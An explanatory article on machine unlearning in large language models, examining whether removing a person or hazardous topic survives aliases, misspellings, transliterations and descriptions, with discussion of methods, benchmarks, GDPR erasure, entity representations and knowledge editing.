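# Does machine unlearning of a person or hazardous term survive aliases and paraphrase?

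## What unlearning is asked to remove

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned chosen material. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang proposed the idea in 2015, and most early work dealt with classifiers, such as programs that sort images. Researchers later applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because these models can reproduce private details, copyrighted passages and dangerous technical knowledge from their training text. The material to remove, called the target, can be a single fact, everything about one person, or a whole technical field.

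Whoever carries out the unlearning usually specifies the target with texts that call it by one name. But users of the model may refer to a person by a nickname, misspell the name, write it in another script, or describe her without naming her. A method can remove the answer for one wording of a question and leave it in place for others. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the unlearning was meant to remove.

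### Weights and retraining

A language model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, used to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. At each position, the model encodes all the preceding text as a vector, the prefix representation, and a final component uses that vector to compute a probability for each possible next token (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026, *Forget What Comes Next*). Training repeats this step over trillions of tokens, adjusting the weights a little each time to make the actual next token more probable.

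A trained model has no database row for Paris that someone could delete. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a systematic review of the field, therefore conclude that truly removing knowledge requires changing the weights. Tracing the knowledge back to its sources is also hard, because one fact may come from many documents. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, compare finding all of them to looking for a needle in a haystack.

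In principle there is a clean solution, which is to train the model again from scratch without the unwanted texts. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the formal version. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the forget set (the part to remove) and $R = D \setminus F$ the retain set (everything else). A model trained on $R$ alone is the reference model, and it sets the standard for true forgetting. Training involves chance, so the comparison is between distributions of models. Exact unlearning requires that the procedure yield the same distribution as training on $R$. Approximate unlearning allows a gap,

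$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau,$$

where $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ the reference model, $\mathcal{L}$ the distribution of each, and $\tau$ the tolerance. The distance can compare weights, or it can compare behaviour on some set of prompts. In everyday use the two sets are much smaller than this definition implies: the forget set is whatever texts or questions the developer hands to the method, and the retain set is a sample of what the model should keep.

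The clean solution is to retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted text, but this is usually impractical for a large model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 180 papers, describes complete retraining as generally infeasible, partly because of the scale of the data and partly because outside auditors cannot access proprietary training sets. A developer can avoid full retraining by splitting the data into parts, saving a copy of the model at each stage, and restarting from a copy saved before the model was trained on the unwanted text. This only works if the developer planned for it before training. Nearly everyone else trains the finished model a little further, with an objective designed to make it forget.

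An invented person makes the terms concrete. Teodora Vashkirin is a clockmaker, born in 1958 in the equally invented town of Lower Ambry, and her mother piloted a ferry. People can refer to her in several ways:

| Kind of reference | Form |
|---|---|
| Canonical name (the form in the forget set) | Teodora Vashkirin |
| Nickname | Wren |
| Transliteration into Cyrillic | Теодора Вашкирин |
| Misspelling | Theodora Vashkrin |
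| Description | the clockmaker who rebuilt the tide clock at Port Sellick |

A forget set for Teodora Vashkirin would contain question-answer pairs such as "What did Teodora Vashkirin's mother do for a living?" and "She piloted a ferry." The retain set would contain pairs about other people, ideally including other clockmakers. The reference model would be trained on data that doesn't mention her under any of the five forms.

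### How the methods work

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the usual problem as a sum of two terms:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\,[\ell_f(y|x;\theta)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in R}\,[\ell_r(y|x;\theta)].$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ its answer, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $\lambda$ the importance of keeping the rest of the model intact. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is typically the ordinary training loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability the model gives the answer. Most new ideas concern the forget loss $\ell_f$.

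Gradient ascent is the oldest and crudest method. It reverses training on the forget set by minimizing $\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, which makes the right answer ever less probable. This quantity has no lower bound. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization* that an example the model has already forgotten keeps changing the weights as much as before, until the model produces gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Gradient difference adds the retain term to counteract this. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) minimize $-L(F) + L(R)$, where $L$ is the average training loss, and draw one retain example for every forget example.

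Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is Zhang and colleagues' repair. It borrows from a training method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and keeps only the rejected half:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

The model before unlearning is $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ is a positive setting. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent times a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable, so examples the model has already unlearned have little effect on further training. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the gradient becomes that of gradient ascent again. The NPO papers call $\pi_0$ the "reference model", but "original model" is less misleading because $\pi_0$ was trained on everything in the forget set.

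Fan and colleagues object to having $\pi_0$ in the formula at all. The original model knew some answers well and others barely, and a loss that pushes every answer away from where it started will spend effort on examples that need none. Their SimNPO drops $\pi_0$ and divides the log-probability by the length of the answer, $|y|$:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\gamma\right),$$

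with $\sigma$ the sigmoid function and $\gamma$ a margin that many users leave at zero. Dropping the anchor may have a price. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that SimNPO models often drift far from the original and lose a good deal of general ability, even with a retain term in place.

Refusal training instead teaches the model a new answer. Maini and colleagues pair each forget question with one of a hundred versions of "I do not know the answer" and train on those pairs in the ordinary way, alongside the retain set. Jin and colleagues call this rejection tuning. The objective rewards the refusal but has no term for what the model still encodes about Teodora's mother.

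Representation misdirection for unlearning, RMU, works inside the model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced the approach. Their first version, under the name CUT, pushed the model's internal vectors in a direction computed from keyword prompts: it subtracted the vector for "You are an expert at" some topic from the vector for "You are a novice at" it. The later version uses a random direction. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, RMU moves the representation of each forget token towards a fixed target $c\mathbf{u}$, where $\mathbf{u}$ is a random unit vector and $c$ a scale, and holds retain tokens where the original model had them:

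$$\mathbb{E}_{F}\,\lVert h_\theta(x)-c\mathbf{u}\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\rVert^2.$$

Here $h_\theta$ and $h_0$ are the representations at a chosen layer in the updated and original models, and $\alpha$ weights the second term. Shkabrii and colleagues give the example of an author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. If every forget representation reached $c\mathbf{u}$, the later layers would receive the same input for both parents, and the model would have to answer questions about their jobs the same way. Their own method, PINT, requires only that the representations carry no information about the next token, so they can still differ.

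All of these forget terms are averages over the forget set. If every question in that set contains "Teodora Vashkirin", the averages don't directly depend on how the model answers questions that use the nickname "Wren". Forgetting may well spread to the nickname, but only as a by-product.

### A fact, a person, a field

The problem depends a good deal on the size of the target. The smallest target is one fact. In what Maini and colleagues call instance-level unlearning, the model should lose the answer to a specific question about a person and keep the rest. For Teodora, it might have to forget her mother's occupation but remember the tide clock. A recent example, *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), works at the level of single scientific claims. Even with one fact, it can be unclear what else the model should forget. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model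 that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop placing the Eiffel Tower in the capital of France.

Entity-level unlearning aims to remove everything a model has learned about an entity, such as a person. Qiu and colleagues note that developers usually reduce this to the smaller problem of unlearning specific texts, by writing or collecting texts about the entity and using them as the forget set. They still consider entity-level unlearning significantly harder, because facts about one entity overlap with facts about others. Jin and colleagues draw a line between facts to remove and facts to keep, using Stephen King as an example. After unlearning him, a model should not be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Yoon and colleagues are less sure that such a line exists. A request to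 forget King could mean removing his biography, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the adaptations.

A hazardous field has no natural list of facts. Li and colleagues want to remove a whole distribution of knowledge from limited samples, so their method doesn't use the test questions and has to generalize from papers and documents on the subject. How much ordinary biology or computer security to remove along with the dangerous material is also a policy decision, because much of what helps an attacker also helps a defender.

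How much a single surviving alias matters therefore depends on what unlearning was meant to remove. If the target was one answer, the alias leaks that answer. If it was a person, the alias may give access to everything the model learned about her. If it was a field, most of the words that lead to it are ordinary technical vocabulary, and nobody can list them all.

### Three collections of test questions

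Most published studies test unlearning on a few public datasets. TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, is the most controlled of them. Maini and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-answer pairs each. They fixed attributes such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, because a trial run without them had produced many authors born in the 1970s and book titles that repeated words like "echoes" and "whispers". A tester first fine-tunes a model on all 200 authors, then applies an unlearning method to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. The tester also asks about the remaining authors, real authors and world facts to check what else the model has lost.

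Because these people are fictional and no other source mentions them, a tester can fine-tune a second model on only the remaining authors and get a reference model with little compute, which is hard to do with real data. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) treats that model as an approximation of the ideal outcome. TOFU's main score, forget quality, comes from a statistical test of whether the unlearned model and the reference model differ in the probabilities they assign to true answers relative to false ones. For aliases, the scoring matters less than one line in the prompt to GPT-4, which required the author's full name in every question. The original TOFU questions therefore use the equivalent of Teodora Vashkirin and never an alias like Wren.

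RWKU, the Real-World Knowledge Unlearning benchmark, gives up that control for realism. Its targets are 200 famous people, whom Jin and colleagues chose for their popularity on Wikipedia. The unlearning method receives the original model and the target's name, usually with a brief description to avoid ambiguity. It receives no forget or retain texts, so Jin and colleagues propose letting the model write its own texts about the person and using those as the forget set.

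RWKU has 13,131 forget probes, built from questions that the open model LLaMA3 8B could answer before any unlearning. Of these, 3,268 are fill-in-the-blank sentences and 2,879 are plain questions. The other 6,984 are harder probes of nine kinds:

- a command placed before the question
- an affirmative phrase placed after it
- role play
- multiple choice
- reverse queries, which describe the target and ask for the name
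- synonyms, including aliases for people and abbreviations for places
- background hints
- a sample question and answer about the target
- questions in French, German or Spanish

The synonym, reverse and foreign-language probes most directly test whether forgetting is tied to a name. Another 11,379 probes test neighbouring knowledge that the model should retain. There is no reference model for comparison, because nobody has trained a LLaMA on data that excludes Stephen King.

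WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, covers hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Its first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions and the later one has 3,668. Specialists wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. Li and colleagues deliberately left out the most sensitive material. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, so the score measures that knowledge only indirectly. The forget set contains biology papers and GitHub pages, and the retain set contains Wikipedia text. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn the chemistry, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. WMDP has no reference model either. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should get about 25% right.

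### The legal standard

Pressure to unlearn information about private persons comes largely from data-protection law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure. According to Ren and colleagues, people can request deletion if their data are no longer necessary or were processed unlawfully, or if they withdraw consent.

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to a person who can be identified "directly or indirectly", whether by name or by other means. If a model outputs that the clockmaker who rebuilt the tide clock at Port Sellick is the daughter of a ferry pilot, and only Teodora Vashkirin fits that description, the output is information about her even though it doesn't name her. Her claim therefore covers descriptions that identify her as well as different spellings of her name.

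Older European guidance on search engines deals with spelling explicitly. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case against Google Spain, that people can have certain links removed from the results of a search on their name. The Article 29 Working Party was an advisory body of national data-protection authorities. Its *Guidelines on the Implementation of the Court of Justice* (2014) note that the ruling uses the word "name" without further specification, and conclude that the right extends to different versions of the name, including family names and different spellings. The right would therefore cover "Vashkirin" alone and, presumably, "Theodora Vashkrin".

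The same paragraph limits delisting to searches by name, and the page should stay reachable through any other search terms. Someone who typed in the description of the clockmaker would still find it. Delisting is therefore narrower than erasure under Article 17, which makes it an imperfect guide to unlearning. The guidelines also interpret the directive that came before the GDPR, and regulators adopted *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) for the current law. The older guidelines still provide a useful minimum standard. An unlearned model that withholds Teodora's data under the canonical spelling but outputs them under a misspelling would fall short of what regulators expected of a search engine in 2014.

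None of this applies to WMDP, because no individual has a right to have a technical field forgotten. The purpose of removing this knowledge is to prevent misuse.

### The dispute over the word

Yoon and colleagues argue that much of this work should not be called unlearning. They would reserve the term for removing a precisely specified set of training data, judged by comparison with a model retrained without that data. Making a model refuse, lowering the probability of an answer or scrambling the model's internal vectors may be worth doing, but in their view these are different tasks that need other names, such as suppression, obfuscation or alignment.

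Their main complaint is that many studies count a model as having forgotten when it fails to produce the reference answer, so a model that refuses every question scores perfectly. They add that this measure can mislead even when the model doesn't refuse. Suppose a company trained a model on mathematical reasoning it had no right to use. After unlearning, the model can no longer answer the questions in that dataset, but it may still solve hard problems because of what the dataset taught it. By their standard, the model may keep that skill only if a model trained without the data would also have it.

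Yoon and colleagues accept that TOFU broadly fits their definition, but they point out that several later studies use its questions without the reference model. They say RWKU instead measures how robustly a model suppresses knowledge, and WMDP measures how far a capability has dropped.

Researchers agree less on how to classify the methods. Ren and colleagues sort them by intention, saying that gradient ascent and NPO aim at removal while refusal training and RMU aim at suppression. Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppression too, because both act on the probability of outputs and neither guarantees a match with retraining. Ren and colleagues partly concede this, since they cite evidence that many removal methods behave like suppression in practice.

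The strict definition is hard to apply, however. Qiu and colleagues hold that a retrained model cannot serve as a direct reference for large language models, so they adopt a looser goal, that the model should no longer memorize the unwanted content and should keep everything else. A real person's request also fits the strict definition badly, because she wants facts about herself removed but cannot list the documents they came from, and the looser definition will probably stay in use for that reason. But Yoon and colleagues are right that forgetting is harder to judge without a reference model. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question about Teodora Vashkirin looks as if it has forgotten her completely, but a model never trained on data about her would sometimes guess, and occasionally guess correctly.

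## How a model gets from a name to facts, and where forgetting can miss

A language model answers a question such as "What did Teodora Vashkirin's mother do for a living?" in roughly two stages. It first builds a representation of the person from the pieces of her name, then retrieves a fact about her. Unlearning can interfere with either stage, and whether someone who asks about her as "Wren" still gets the answer depends on which one it changes.

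### From tokens to a subject

A tokenizer first cuts the question into tokens. Common words usually form one token each, while rare names break into fragments, so "Teodora Vashkirin" might become "Te", "odora", " V", "ash", "kir" and "in". The model maps each token to a fixed vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, about thirty in a small open model. In each layer, a component called attention moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. In most models, attention moves information only from earlier positions to later ones, so the whole name is first available at its last token.

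Much of what researchers know about this process comes from damaging a model and then repairing it piece by piece. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the procedure, causal tracing, in 2022, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to newer models. The tester adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's name, which makes the correct answer less probable. The tester then restores the original state at one position and layer, and measures how much of the lost probability comes back:

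$$\text{recovery}=\frac{P_{\text{restored}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

In LLaMA-3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two ordinary language models that write from left to right, recovery peaks at the last token of the name, in the early to middle layers. The peak is between 65% and 86%, depending on the model and how confident it was in the answer. In diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead, recovery mostly peaks at the same place. The peak is lower because recall involves more layers and positions.

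In 2023 Mor Geva and colleagues described the next step, in which attention in later layers carries the requested attribute from the name to the end of the question, where the model produces its answer.

### Other names start as other tokens

The misspelling "Theodora Vashkrin" probably shares a few tokens with the canonical name. "Wren" and the Cyrillic form share none, and "Wren" may start with the same vector as the word for the bird. These names can lead to the same facts only if training taught the model to connect them somewhere in its layers.

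Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, tested whether this happens for real entities. They recorded a model's vector at the last token of each mention and checked whether mentions of the same entity formed a cluster separate from other entities. A score of 1 means the clusters match the entities perfectly. For entities with several names, Llama-2 7B's overall score rose from 0.30 at layer 0 to 0.81 at layer 8, then declined in later layers. So early layers bring different names for the same entity together, though imperfectly.

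How well this works depends on how different the names look. Sakata and colleagues counted the single-character changes needed to turn one name into another and divided by the length of the longer name. All five of their models did notably worse when an entity's names averaged more than 0.8 on this measure. For the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, Llama-2 7B scored only 0.5. By the same formula, "Theodora Vashkrin" is 0.12 away from Teodora's canonical name, "Wren" is 0.88 away and the Cyrillic form is 0.94 away. The test also helped the models by presenting each sentence twice and taking the vector from the second copy, whereas a short question about Wren offers much less context.

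Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for "entity cells", single neurons that give access to an entity. For each of 200 popular entities, they ran varied prompts about it through seven models and picked the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently at the last token of the name. In Qwen2.5 7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 cut the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996.

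They also tried the reverse, replacing an entity's name with "X", giving that position an average entity vector, and switching on the entity's neuron. For 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, a correct first token appeared among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on another entity's neuron.

Importantly for aliases, Yona and colleagues usually found the same neuron under misspellings of Barack Obama, variants of "FBI" and the name of Paris in several languages. They interpret this as access to the entity's identity regardless of spelling. But three very famous entities are limited evidence for that interpretation, and the causal evidence was weaker in most of the other models. Their list also assigns one neuron to both Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, another to Japan and the Empire of Japan, and another to Troy and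 Helen of Troy. Each pair ends in the same word, and the search looked at the last token, so some of these neurons may respond to a word more than to an entity.

Models' answers vary more with the name used than the evidence from clusters and neurons suggests. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked for the same facts under different names taken from Wikipedia's redirect pages. In a first trial with the open model Pythia-12B, changing only the name changed whether the answer was correct in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs of questions. Their counts imply that, of the questions the model answered correctly with the Wikipedia title, it got about 40% wrong with the other name. Pythia answered "DJ" when asked for David Guetta's occupation, but "actor" when asked about Jack Back, his pseudonym. In 608 pairs the model was correct only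 with the other name, so the Wikipedia title isn't always the best way to get a fact from a model.

They then built a larger dataset, RedirectQA, with 14,672 facts, and tested 13 models on it. Spelling variants such as a missing accent changed the outcome least, aliases and abbreviations changed it most, and common errors generally fell in between.

Even so, the models do not seem to store facts separately for each name. Nishida and colleagues estimated how often each name appeared in the training text of models whose data are public. Accuracy under an alias depended on both how common that alias was and how often the entity appeared under any name. For Pythia-12B, the entity's total frequency had a correlation of 0.146 with accuracy after they controlled for the alias's own frequency. The alias's frequency had a correlation of 0.064 after they controlled for the entity's total. Both correlations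 are small, but they suggest that text about David Guetta helps a model answer questions about Jack Back.

### Two predictions

Suppose a model maps "Teodora Vashkirin" and "Wren" to the same representation before unlearning. If unlearning changes that representation, or how later layers read facts from it, the model should do similarly badly on questions that use either name. It should also do badly on questions that use a description, such as "the clockmaker who rebuilt the tide clock at Port Sellick", if the description led to the same representation before unlearning. Unlearning may also damage the model's knowledge of anything else that relies on that representation, such as a namesake.

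If unlearning changes only the path from the canonical name's tokens, questions that use that name should fail, while questions that use "Wren" should still work. Questions with the misspelled name should be partly affected, because the misspelling shares tokens with the canonical name. This would be suppression, because the model still holds the facts.

Real training will often produce a mixture of the two effects, since methods such as gradient ascent can adjust weights throughout the model. The change can also be narrower than either effect. Training on the question about Teodora's mother may change that answer but leave other facts about Teodora accessible, even under her full name.

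A tester can compare these predictions only for names that led the model to the right facts before unlearning. If the model never linked Wren to Teodora, it fails questions about Wren before and after unlearning, whatever the method did.

### How far ordinary models depend on the name

Descriptions are harder than aliases because the model has to work out whom the question is about. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) measured how much this reduces the performance of ordinary models, before any unlearning. They selected 481 technology figures, tennis players and actors, and ranked them by a combination of Wikipedia page views, number of references and article length. They kept people from the top and bottom tenth of each field, leaving out anyone with a very short article.

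They extracted facts about each person from a January 2023 Wikipedia snapshot, replaced names and pronouns with "the subject", and checked by hand that every description fitted only one person. Each question gives one fact and offers four others, one of which is about the same person. For Teodora, the question might mention the tide clock, and the correct option might mention the ferry. A person with $N$ facts yields $N(N-1)$ questions, and the benchmark has 7,074 questions in total.

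Maharjan and Liu needed three versions of their multiple-choice questions to remove shortcuts. In the first, models could match pronouns. In the second, they could still use phrases such as "Best Actress" to eliminate options. The final version therefore takes its wrong options from people of the same gender and popularity group as the subject, and within 25 years of them. As a control, Maharjan and Liu put the subject's name back into the question.

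The table gives accuracy with the name, then with only the description, in percent.

| People | Llama-3 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, famous | 70.7 → 54.0 | 74.5 → 62.0 | 97.6 → 92.5 | 98.8 → 96.1 |
| Technology, obscure | 42.5 → 40.0 | 56.7 → 56.7 | 89.1 → 76.6 | 91.6 → 80.7 |
| Tennis, famous | 52.0 → 40.5 | 58.0 → 47.8 | 93.4 → 87.3 | 93.4 → 88.1 |
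| Tennis, obscure | 37.9 → 37.2 | 56.6 → 53.6 | 85.1 → 78.0 | 84.8 → 79.1 |
| Actors, famous | 64.8 → 52.0 | 54.1 → 44.0 | 96.8 → 95.4 | 99.1 → 98.5 |
| Actors, obscure | 33.6 → 31.0 | 40.3 → 41.0 | 77.6 → 56.9 | 78.4 → 61.7 |

The two small models lose between 10 and 17 points on famous people. They lose hardly anything on obscure people, mainly because they do badly on them even with the name. Llama, for example, scores only 33.6% on obscure actors with the name, and random guessing would score 25%. The larger models, which Maharjan and Liu tested in April and May 2026, lose at most about 6 points on famous people. Their largest losses are on obscure actors, at 20.63 points for GPT-5.4 and 16.73 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

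Maharjan and Liu conclude that dependence on names is inherent in how these models retrieve facts. That seems too strong, given that Claude loses only 0.6 points on famous actors. The description task also requires the model to work out which actor is being described, and a model that can't do this will fail even if it could recall every fact about the actor when given the name.

Models that reason in writing often write this step out. Qwen3 8B would write the person's name and then compare the options. When Maharjan and Liu instructed it not to mention the name, its accuracy fell to 63% on a sample of questions it had previously answered correctly. A model may therefore get from a description to the facts through the canonical name, although in their tests unlearned models could often still do this.

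Unlearning tests should treat these gaps as a baseline. Even if GPT-5.4 had unlearned nothing, a tester who asked about obscure actors only by description would find 43% of the answers wrong. A wrong answer may therefore show weak recall rather than forgetting. To tell them apart, the tester needs the original model's results for the same wording, or should keep only the questions that the original model answered correctly.

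### What knowledge editing shows about aliases

Knowledge editing changes a single fact in a trained model, for example by giving the musician Prince a new sibling. Its methods are useful here because some of them act directly on the place where the subject's representation forms. ROME and its extension MEMIT treat an MLP's weight matrix $W$ as a memory that maps a key $k$, which the model computes at the last token of the subject, to a value. To store a new value $v^*$ for one key, MEMIT adds

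$$\Delta=(v^*-Wk)\,k^\top(C+kk^\top)^{-1},$$

where $C$ summarizes the keys already in use. Now take an alias with key $k'$. The edit changes its output by

$$\Delta k'=(v^*-Wk)\,\big[k^\top(C+kk^\top)^{-1}k'\big].$$

The bracketed term is a single number that measures how closely the two keys match. If "Wren" produces almost the same key as "Teodora Vashkirin", the edit carries over almost fully. If the keys are unrelated, the number is near zero and the alias still retrieves the old fact.

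Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, using a test called subject aliasing. After changing who a model names as Prince's sibling, they asked it for the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson. Accuracy was at least 86.8% in every combination of model, method and dataset. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* repeats the test on 100 edits in four newer models, and the alias score is 100% in all six conditions. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) also uses the test.

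For these scores, Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked under the original name, and only test questions that the model could answer before the edit. In the newer experiment, between 18% and 99% of the edits worked under the original name. An alias like "Prince Roger Nelson" also contains the canonical name, which makes it an easier test than Wren.

Scores were much lower for descriptions. Another of their tests asks for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince). On GPT-2, the three editing methods averaged between 13.6% and 39.1% on questions of this type. One plausible reason is that the subject's last token here belongs to the record company's name, so the model may not identify Prince until after the layers that the edit changed.

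Editing results therefore support the idea that several names share one representation. Unlearning may not change that representation, because most unlearning methods fine-tune the model on examples and do not target a chosen site. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares fine-tuning with MEMIT on 500 edits to the diffusion model LLaDA. Fine-tuning produced the new answer for 99% of the original prompts but only 28% of paraphrases, while MEMIT produced it for 91% and 56%. The alias scores from editing therefore probably overstate how well fine-tuning methods handle aliases.

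### What the forget set leaves out

If forgetting stays close to the training examples, the choice of examples matters a great deal. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, tested this with 20 of TOFU's fictitious authors. They taught a model ten facts about each author, used gradient ascent to remove five, and checked what happened to the other five.

Their analysis starts from a simple approximation. One step of gradient ascent on a forget set $F$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the loss on any other set of questions $D$ by about

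$$\Delta\mathcal{L}(D)\approx\eta\,\langle g_F,g_D\rangle,$$

where $g_F$ and $g_D$ are the average gradients on the two sets. Forgetting spreads from $F$ to $D$ to the extent that their gradients point the same way. The same reasoning applies if $D$ consists of questions about Wren.

After 60 steps, the average probability of the correct answer had fallen from 0.995 to 0.31 for the five facts in the forget set. It had also fallen to 0.62 for the other five facts about the same authors and to 0.66 for facts about other authors. These last two drops were similar, and when Kim and colleagues subtracted the general damage, they found that almost no forgetting had spread from the forget set to other facts about the same author.

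TOFU's questions use the author's full name, so the canonical name still led to the omitted facts. Gradient ascent had mostly changed the answers to the questions in the forget set, without erasing the author's shared representation or blocking the path from the name to the facts. This may be less true of real people, who appear in thousands of training documents, than of invented authors with ten facts each.

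Weitao Ma and colleagues studied the same problem in a 2025 analysis of entity-level unlearning. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their findings: many methods still behave as if they were unlearning individual examples, and the results depend heavily on the quality of the forget set. Li, Zhang and colleagues also found a large effect of the forget set when they ran NPO with several of them on RWKU's famous people. Before unlearning, the score on questions about the target was 0.68, where lower means more forgetting. It stayed at 0.68 with one forget set and fell to 0.33 with their own. Their set also did more damage to neighbouring knowledge, reducing that score from 0.69 to 0.40.

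Li, Zhang and colleagues build their forget set by questioning the model repeatedly about the target, keeping the items that appear often in its answers, and asking further questions about those items. Kim and colleagues also prompt the model to list what it has memorized. Both approaches find facts that a person requesting deletion might not think of. But both start from a name or short description of the target, so they may miss an alias.

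Adding as much as possible to the forget set can damage knowledge the model should keep. When Kim and colleagues added five facts per author that the model had never learned, the probability of correct answers about other authors fell to 0.41, compared with 0.66 without the additions, while the requested facts were hardly more forgotten. They tested only added facts, but aliases the model never learned could plausibly do similar harm.

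## Using entity resolution to choose which names to test

To test whether unlearning carries over to other names, a tester first needs a list of them. Methods for building one come from entity resolution, which means deciding whether two records or mentions refer to the same thing. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) traces the practice to 1946, when Halbert Dunn described record linkage as assembling the pages of each person's "Book of Life" from records of birth, marriage, health and death. Dunn expected to match these records mainly by birth certificate number. People who ask a chatbot about someone don't supply that number, so a tester must rely on names and facts alone.

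Record linkage usually involves collecting candidates, putting them in a common form, ruling out pairs that are unlikely to match, scoring the rest, accepting those above a threshold and checking doubtful cases by hand. In an unlearning test, each pair consists of the target and a name or description that might refer to it.

### Collecting candidate names

To find nicknames, a tester needs an existing list, because no rule about letters or sounds leads from "Teodora Vashkirin" to "Wren". Wikidata, the free database that accompanies Wikipedia, stores a main label and other names for each entity in many languages and sometimes marks a name as a birth name, pseudonym or nickname. ParaNames, a table built from Wikidata, has about 140 million names for 16.8 million entities in more than 400 languages (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *When Names Cross Scripts*).

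These tables need checking. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of names for the same person from Wikidata, each written in both Latin script and Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. They removed entries that ran several aliases together, had notes in brackets, or gave different names in the two scripts. Of the 601 pairs they kept, 176 are labelled in Wikidata as involving birth names, 13 pseudonyms and only 8 nicknames. The other 404 are aliases with no stated type.

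Coverage also varies by language. Gopal and colleagues needed 760 Malayalam names for 380 of the same people, but Wikidata had only 171 in exactly that form. They produced 571 by machine transliteration and had a Malayalam speaker check them. All of these people were well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, and most private people are not. If Teodora asked a company to delete what its model knows about her, she might be the only source for her nickname.

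Synonyms for technical terms are often easier to find, because specialists maintain registries of them. PubChem, a database run by the US National Institutes of Health, gives each chemical compound an identifier and a list of names. Its record for aspirin includes acetylsalicylic acid, 2-acetoxybenzoic acid, brand names and the registry number 50-78-2. Each identifier stands for a chemical structure, so the listed names refer to the same compound even when they look unrelated.

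Choosing names by similar spelling would mislead a tester. It takes 16 single-character changes to turn "acetylsalicylic acid" into "aspirin", but only 6 to turn it into "salicylic acid", a different compound found in acne creams. A registry can still contain ambiguous names, since "ASA" is short for both acetylsalicylic acid and the American Statistical Association. A registry also can't be used to determine where a technical field ends, because each record covers one substance.

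### Normalising and narrowing

Normalising removes differences that don't affect identity, such as capitals, punctuation and word order. Matching can fail without it. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) found that, in a simulation with voter records, string-based methods handled misspellings well but failed when the first and last name fields were swapped, or when the full name was in one field with the surname first.

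Names in other scripts must also be converted to Latin letters. A common English scheme turns the Cyrillic Теодора Вашкирин back into exactly "Teodora Vashkirin", though a German writer would more likely spell the surname "Waschkirin". Conversion often works much less well. Gopal and colleagues tried five automatic schemes on their Devanagari names, and the schemes produced the usual Latin spelling for only 0.8% to 4.5% of them. This is probably partly because 489 of the 601 people were of foreign origin. Marathi writers had already respelled their names by sound, and converting the result back doesn't restore the original spelling. Some of the schemes also use accents or capital letters that ordinary spelling lacks. A tester who relied on automatic conversion alone would therefore often ask about a spelling that nobody uses.

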